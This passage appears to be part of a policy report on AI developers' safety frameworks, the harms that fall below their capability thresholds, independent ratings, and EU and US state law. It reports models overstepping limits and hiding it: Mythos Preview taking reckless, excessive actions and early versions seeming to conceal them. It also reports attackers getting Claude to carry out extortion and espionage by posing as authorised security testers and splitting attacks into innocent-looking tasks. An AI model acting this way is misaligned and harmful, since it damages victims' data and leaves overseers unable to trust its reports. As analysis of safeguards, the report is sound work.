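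### Which harms the baseline reduces and which it delays

Baseline safeguards reduce harm most when the person gives up easily. Someone who asks on impulse for help tracking a former partner may stop after a refusal, especially if the alternative takes time and effort. The safeguards also hinder people who need a hosted model continually, such as those running a large fraud, because each ban interrupts their work. The most persistent groups can still pay for new accounts and continue.

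Baseline safeguards mostly delay a determined person who needs only a few answers. The delay may be minutes or hours, depending on the model and the subject. Anthropic's threat model for biological weapons allowed an attacker up to a year, and a few hours would hardly affect such a project, but a delay that long could matter a great deal when someone is acting in anger.

The first person to remove a downloadable model's refusals has to spend time fine-tuning it, but later users can download the modified version. When a developer hosts its own model, it can use the delay that safeguards cause to spot an attacker, close the account or fix the weakness. A developer that has made the weights public can release a safer version, but it cannot make anyone stop using the old one.

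## Harms that occur below the thresholds

One criticism of safety frameworks is that a model can do serious harm without reaching any capability threshold. Each threshold covers only the largest harms in one subject. A model can help someone extort money from a hospital, or worsen a user's delusions, and still require only the baseline safeguards. The best evidence for this criticism concerns cybercrime, and much of it comes from Anthropic's own investigations.

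### Hacking ability in Anthropic's version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, had thresholds for weapons and AI research but none for hacking. Instead, cyber operations was the only entry on a separate list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2. This covered models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

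Anthropic promised an "ongoing assessment" of this ability. It would consult experts, test models before or after release, consider restricting access to the most capable ones, and record any notable results alongside its Capability Reports. It hoped to publish updates about every six months.

None of these steps would have moved a model out of the baseline. However good a model was at hacking, it needed ASL-3 safeguards only if it also reached a threshold for weapons or AI research. Anthropic said that it did not yet know where to set a cyber threshold, and that the same abilities might help defenders enough to make a stronger standard unnecessary. It treated this uncertainty differently from uncertainty about biology. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out a danger from biological weapons, whereas its doubt about cyberattacks led only to more study.

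### The extortion and espionage campaigns

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money to keep it private. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and disguised malware as Microsoft software. It then sorted the stolen files, analyzed the victims' finances to calculate how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

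Three months later, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) described a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to several copies of Claude.

| | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign |
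|---|---|---|
| Targets | At least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, and government and religious bodies | About 30, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies |
| Outcome | Stolen personal, financial and medical records; ransom demands from $75,000 to more than $500,000 | A handful of confirmed intrusions |
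| Claude's share of the work | Work at every stage, with a person directing | 80–90% of the tactical work |
| What the attackers told Claude | That they were authorised security testers | That they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences |

Anthropic based the 80–90% estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In its shorter summary of the campaign, Anthropic wrote that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per target. Claude also made the attackers' work harder by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret.

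It is less clear how much of the extortion work the model did. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic said that people were still very much in charge of the same operation. Both descriptions can be true if Klein meant that Claude worked on every stage, but they give quite different impressions of how much a person had to do.

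Anthropic detected the espionage in mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity triggered its monitoring. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. In the extortion case it banned the accounts on discovery, but did not explain how it first noticed the activity. Before the ban, the criminal had potentially affected 17 organisations in about a month.

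Even if all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that the frameworks are meant to address. The ransoms are a poor measure of the harm to patients whose records were stolen, but by any plausible estimate the campaign fell far short of a catastrophe.

### Which models and safeguards were in use

Anthropic named Claude Code in both accounts but not the model it was running. The Hacker News (2025) dated the extortion to July 2025, but Anthropic later wrote that it had identified the operation in June. In either month, a Claude Code user could have chosen Sonnet 4, which was under ASL-2, or Opus 4, which was under ASL-3. It is therefore unclear which standard covered the model used in the extortion, and the same is true of the espionage campaign.

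Whether the attackers used an ASL-3 model probably made little difference to these attacks, because Anthropic had aimed the extra deployment measures on those models narrowly at weapons-related tasks. The safeguards against hacking were refusal training, a usage policy and misuse detection, whichever model the attackers used. By November, the detection included classifiers for cyber misuse.

A less prominent case points more clearly to ASL-2. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal who sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a copy, and who apparently could not have written working malware without Claude. The first advertisement dates from January 2025, when every Claude model was under ASL-2, so if Claude helped with that version, it did so under the baseline safeguards. The biological threshold was meant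 to catch models that enable a person with few skills to make a weapon, but the same kind of uplift in cybercrime had no effect on a model's safety level, even though it produced ransomware that was put up for sale.

After the extortion campaign, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of activity, added another detection method and shared technical details with partners. After the espionage, it improved its cyber classifiers and started work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic has not said when the espionage began, so it is impossible to tell whether the August improvements helped catch it or failed to prevent it.

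### What happened to the method afterwards

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the method Anthropic had seen in the espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anyone can now download software that does much of the same coordination. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

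Another attacker stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Account bans are a weak defence against stolen keys, because the developer sees a paying customer with a normal history, and closing the account also cuts off the victim.

The attackers in these cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have much stronger safeguards against it. This is some evidence that stronger safeguards work. However, attackers who could get what they needed from Opus had little reason to try a better-protected model, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

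A cyber threshold like OpenAI's probably would not have prevented any of this, even if version 2.2 had included one. OpenAI had its threshold throughout 2025 and did not treat any model as having reached it until February 2026. The espionage group also relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, so a threshold based on discovering unknown software flaws might not have covered the danger at all. But the entry on Anthropic's list included running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect, which is a fair description of what Claude did in September 2025. If that wording had been a threshold, Anthropic would have had to decide whether its models had reached it and explain its decision.

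Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still has no cyber threshold, but the company has become more cautious in practice. In April 2026, it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic said explicitly that the policy had not required this decision.

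### Persuasion and harm to users

Before April 2025, the beta version of OpenAI's framework barred the company from releasing a model that still scored high for persuasion after mitigation. Version 2 has no such limit, because OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of them "require solutions at a systemic or societal level".

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and its policies restrict their use for campaigning and lobbying. It also investigates covert influence operations and supports technical standards for showing where content came from. In the same document, it said it would continue to study how its models affect users' emotional well-being.

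Anthropic recognised in version 2.2 of its policy that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out because it thought the ability was too poorly understood. Google DeepMind's framework includes a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's reasoning is sound for political messages, whose effects depend on election law, the press and what other people are saying. It is less convincing for a private conversation between a chatbot and a distressed person, where the developer controls one side of the exchange.

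Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over the harm that ChatGPT may do to its users. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports the state's claim that the company suppressed internal safety warnings and marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks. The suit cites a mass shooting at Florida State University and failures to protect children, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, and Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida wants civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13.

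Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that Altman and ChatGPT had "chosen profit over public safety", according to Bloomberg Law. Florida still has to prove the allegations in its suit. Later in June, a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI on a wide range of topics. A spokesperson, responding to the investigation rather than the suit, said that the company was cooperating, took the concerns seriously and worked to bring AI's benefits to people safely and responsibly, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

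If the allegations are true, a lower capability threshold would not have solved the problem. A chatbot can agree with a user's delusion without any expert knowledge, and a more capable model may be better at recognising one. The harm depends on how the model tends to behave and how many people use it. Suppose a service has 500 million users and one in a million is seriously harmed each year because of something the chatbot wrote. That would be 500 people a year, even though no single event would be a disaster and the model would not have a dangerous ability that a test could detect.

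### Misbehaviour by the model itself

The baseline safeguards mainly restrain customers. Refusals, account bans and filters do little to stop a model from pursuing a goal in ways its user did not want, or from concealing what it has done. Anthropic acknowledged this gap in version 2.2 of its policy, where it said that future risks, such as a model trying to subvert its operators' goals, might require changes to the policy.

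At that time, Anthropic had to make a case about misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend) only for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI likewise requires a report on misalignment safeguards only for a model that has reached High or Critical in some tracked category. A model below High in every category needs no such report, even if tests show that it deceives people.

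A model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe can't cause one on its own initiative, but it could still delete a customer's files or report that a failed job had succeeded.

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the research threshold, so it did not have to make a case about misalignment. It still published a sabotage risk report on the model in February 2026, as it had promised.

Two months later, Mythos Preview showed why this kind of report is useful. Anthropic found the model unusually reliable and gave it more freedom than earlier models, with less frequent human involvement. But on rare occasions it took reckless and excessive measures to finish a difficult task, and early versions sometimes seemed to hide this. Mythos Preview was presumably below Anthropic's threshold for automated research, since Anthropic judged the later Mythos 5.1 to be below it.

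Greater reliability can increase the total number of failures, because people give a reliable model more work and watch it less closely. A model that misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 will do so about once every ten days if it completes 1,000 tasks a day, and ten times a day if it completes 100,000. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data. In its analysis of the model's risks, it considered whether an AI with that kind of access could tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

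Anthropic's framework now covers this danger more directly. Version 3.4 has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act independently and covertly. A model can therefore reach the threshold partly because of the work people give it. If one does, Anthropic plans to describe the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its Risk Reports. The threshold still covers only sabotage that could substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe, so it excludes the deleted files and false progress reports.

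OpenAI's framework has a different gap, which is in when the safeguards apply. It requires misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI's leading models were already above the High threshold in cybersecurity by July 2026, but the models that broke into Hugging Face that month were undergoing a test.

### The developers' reply

Developers say they made the frameworks narrow on purpose. OpenAI explained that it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than expand to cover all of the company's obligations. Both companies address other harms through usage policies, training, monitoring and research on social effects.

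A capability threshold is useful only if some models are above it and others below. Almost any current language model can write a convincing fraudulent email, so a threshold for fraud would put nearly every model in the same class and would not help the developer decide which ones needed more protection. Adding dozens of lesser harms to a framework could also take up the time of the few people who know how to assess a biological weapons risk.

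Developers can also learn from smaller harms in a way they cannot from a catastrophe. Anthropic found the extortion campaign, banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve detection. It also argues that the abilities attackers misuse are crucial for defence, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage case. Withholding every model that could help a hacker would deprive defenders of those models too.

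The argument that these harms can be corrected afterward is stronger for society than for the victims. A hospital can repair its network, but it cannot make stolen medical records private again, and nobody can reverse a suicide. Other attackers can also copy a method faster than defenders can correct the problem. Anthropic stopped the accounts behind the espionage campaign within days of identifying them, but within a year many other attackers were using the same method.

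### Tests, deadlines and public reporting

In some respects, the other policies do less about lesser harms than the frameworks do about catastrophic ones, although the reply assumes they do as much. Under version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its reports on misuse have no fixed schedule. They appeared in March, August and November 2025, then not again until September 2026, and the espionage method spread during those ten months.

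A Risk Report must cover every publicly deployed model, describe the safeguards and their effectiveness, and assess the remaining risk. The misuse reports describe a selection of the most notable and novel cases, which Anthropic says are not typical. They are useful to other companies and the police, but readers cannot work out from them how common an attack is or what proportion Anthropic catches. Anthropic also publishes totals of banned accounts, but readers cannot work out either figure from those.

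Outside scrutiny is also stronger for catastrophic risks, though far from complete. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, and a third party checks about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic's own threat intelligence team investigates cases of ordinary misuse and writes the reports on them.

The largest difference is what happens after a bad test result. OpenAI cannot sell a model that reaches High in its framework until it has sufficient safeguards in place. It has removed persuasion from the framework, so a persuasion score can no longer block a sale. Anthropic tests how often its models refuse harmful requests and publishes many of the results, but version 2.2 of its policy set no minimum refusal rate. When Claude Haiku 4.5 refused fewer than six in ten harmful computer tasks, the policy did not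 require Anthropic to improve that rate before releasing the model.

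## Independent ratings and legal requirements

Independent ratings can embarrass a developer but are not binding. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on large AI models that apply whether or not a model has reached its developer's capability thresholds. For a model below those thresholds, satisfying the raters and the American laws mostly means providing better evidence and disclosing more. The EU's rules may also require stronger safeguards, mainly to protect model weights from theft.

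### Scores for the written frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study carried out at the non-profit research organisation SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores cover only what each framework commits the company to, so a company gets no credit for good practices it leaves out of the document.

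| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |

A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would score 54% overall. The authors accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

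The three developers scored poorly on stating a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. OpenAI scored 16%, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored less than 10%. OpenAI gives figures for severe harm, but does not say what probability of it would be acceptable. One model might have a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to a disaster on that scale, and another a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI would be willing to release both with baseline safeguards.

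No company showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk within its tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it gave reasons for matching particular security levels to particular capabilities. Those reasons apply to models that have reached a threshold, so they do little to justify accepting models below it.

The companies also scored between 0% and 10% on looking for kinds of risk they have not already listed. This is a serious omission because a finding that a model is below every threshold covers only the risks on the developer's list.

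Some marks for testing were much higher. OpenAI scored 90% for its account of how it draws out a model's full abilities, and Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it would test. Both scored lower for letting third parties repeat their capability tests, with 50% for Anthropic and 25% for OpenAI, and both kept the right to decide whether to involve third parties. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

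Two of the three scores are for frameworks that the companies have since replaced. Stelling and colleagues credited Anthropic with describing its ASL-2 measures in detail, whereas it described its ASL-3 measures mostly as outcomes. Anthropic dropped the ASL-2 list in version 3, so it might lose some of those marks. Google DeepMind lost marks for having a single threshold for most risks, and it might regain some of them because it has since added Tracked Capability Levels.

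### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, choosing how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

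| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Overall, all six domains | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

The grade for current harms comes closest to rating the baseline safeguards. It covers results on safety benchmarks, protection against harmful fine-tuning, user privacy, and the company's response to serious incidents. On the institute's scale, a C means occasional moderate failures, with serious harms mostly under control. But the domain also includes watermarking and military use, so a company's grade can fall for reasons unrelated to refusals or misuse detection. The institute treats benchmark results as a minimum and thinks the domain probably understates actual harm.

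For risk assessment, the reviewers looked at the evidence behind findings that a model is above or below a threshold. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute examined, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

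The Future of Life Institute recommends that all three companies make their thresholds measurable. It also recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and accept independent audits. These changes would make a developer's finding that a model is below the thresholds more trustworthy, but none of the institute's main recommendations to the three companies sets a minimum level of protection for such a model.

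### What the raters reward

All three companies responded to the institute's survey, and their policies partly answer the demand for numbers. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a passage in which Microsoft defends thresholds stated in words rather than numbers, saying they offer flexibility while the science is at an early stage.

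SaferAI's criteria give a lot of weight to numbers. For its July 2025 scores, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), SaferAI divided the marks for defining a risk tolerance equally among three criteria, two of which required figures. A company that described its tolerance clearly but only in words could therefore earn at most a third of the marks. xAI scored 71%, compared with 20% for OpenAI, 8% for Anthropic and 3% for Google DeepMind.

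xAI's lead did not show that it managed its risks better. In August 2025 it dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework. A year after the high score, the institute's reviewers found no procedure linking xAI's thresholds to its release decisions.

Full quantification may also be too much to expect. Aviation regulators have decades of data on accidents and component failures, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks. A company could publish a figure that looks precise but is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Still, a rough figure with a stated range would let outsiders challenge the company's reasoning and notice if the company later accepted more risk.

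The SaferAI study measures whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. The study acknowledges that a company could score well for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. A high score is therefore poor evidence that models below the threshold are safe. SaferAI disclosed in the study that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

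The two ratings are not fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for the safety frameworks domain and drew on its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both ratings. However, SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute gave Google DeepMind a C overall and Meta a D+. SaferAI attributes such differences to its focus on written commitments, and it marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

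### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

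Signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This applies even if a company leaves one of them out of its own framework, as OpenAI did with persuasion and Anthropic with cyberattack. Model evaluations should also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which partly covers the unlisted risks that SaferAI found companies neglecting.

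For each risk, the developer must define tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. Google's public distinction between "significant" and "severe" harm looks too vague to meet this standard by itself, though signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and may give it more detail than they publish.

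Under the Code, a developer that judges a model's risks acceptable may sell the model, but must maintain appropriate safety mitigations throughout its life and keep checking that the risks remain acceptable. The mitigations must be robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning for the risk in question. This standard adds little in practice for a model that could not contribute much to a disaster even without safeguards. The Code does not set a minimum refusal rate or require a classifier guard on every model.

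The Code is stricter about theft. A developer must choose a security goal that covers insiders and non-state outside attackers. ASL-2 security was aimed mainly at opportunistic attackers, so the Code could require more than ASL-2 did for a model below all of Anthropic's thresholds. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Now that models as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro are available, the exemption probably covers many small below-threshold models.

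The Code also reduces the testing needed for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must either have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published. The developer must know the earlier model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The new model must score no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also not foresee any new route to harm or know of any difference between the models that would raise the risk.

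If a model qualifies under the rule for a given risk, the developer does not have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk. This exemption is sensible for a smaller or slightly revised model. Because the new model must not score higher than the old one, a developer could not use the rule to exempt a long series of small improvements. The rule's main weakness is that the light benchmarks can miss a specialised gain.

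### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law therefore covers a large model even if it does badly on every test of dangerous capability, but may exempt a capable model trained with less computing power.

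A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds and tests whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. With each new model, the company must publish a report that lists the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, and describes how much outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

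Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A company could break the law by announcing that a model was safely below a threshold when its own tests suggested otherwise. There is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a sincere mistake that leaves a dangerous model with only baseline safeguards would probably not be a violation.

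New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have required stronger safeguards on a model that was below its developer's thresholds but still dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

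### Harms between the two definitions

California and New York define catastrophic risk at a much smaller scale than the companies' main frameworks do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition.

| Document | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | More than $1 billion |
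| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 | No general figure; existential threats or destabilisation of global systems | No figure |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 | No figure for significant or severe harm | No figure |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's figures are about 40 times California's for people harmed and 200 times for financial damage. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's figure but not OpenAI's. So would a cyberattack like NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate.

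SB 53 counts an incident only if a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. If a person directed an attack like NotPetya and used a model to write the code, the incident might not qualify, even though the damage would be large enough. That would exclude a likely form of misuse. People directed both the extortion campaign and the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025.

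Many harms fall below even the legal figures. The ransoms demanded in the extortion campaign were far below $1 billion. Harm that a chatbot does to many users in separate conversations would not meet the legal definition either, because only people harmed in a single incident count toward the total.

### The companies' compliance documents

Anthropic and OpenAI have each addressed the gap by writing a second document rather than lowering the thresholds in their main frameworks. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions separately.

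Anthropic first published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, the March 2026 version covers large-scale harms, including more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic defines tiers for each risk, with safety margins, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable based on its scale, probability and likely consequences. The framework includes cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which have no thresholds in Anthropic's main policy. It applies mainly to models Anthropic has released externally, and to only some internal uses.

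A Claude model can therefore be below every threshold in the main policy and still need an assessment of whether it could contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack. If Anthropic found that risk unacceptable, it would have a reason to add safeguards that its main policy does not require.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same two figures. It requires a written justification for a model in its lowest tier, but no particular safeguard. When OpenAI announced the framework in May 2026, it said the document also covers harmful manipulation. This brings persuasion back into a formal risk process a year after OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework.

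These documents subject a below-threshold model to more scrutiny than the main frameworks provide for, but they would not necessarily change its protections. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require a company to raise a low refusal rate, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's on harmful computer tasks. The EU Code would require this only if the refusals were needed to keep a systemic risk acceptable.

SB 53 may also discourage companies from writing down what their baseline contains. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fine is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. But a company that describes its baseline safeguards only in general terms has much less to violate than one that commits to a detailed list.
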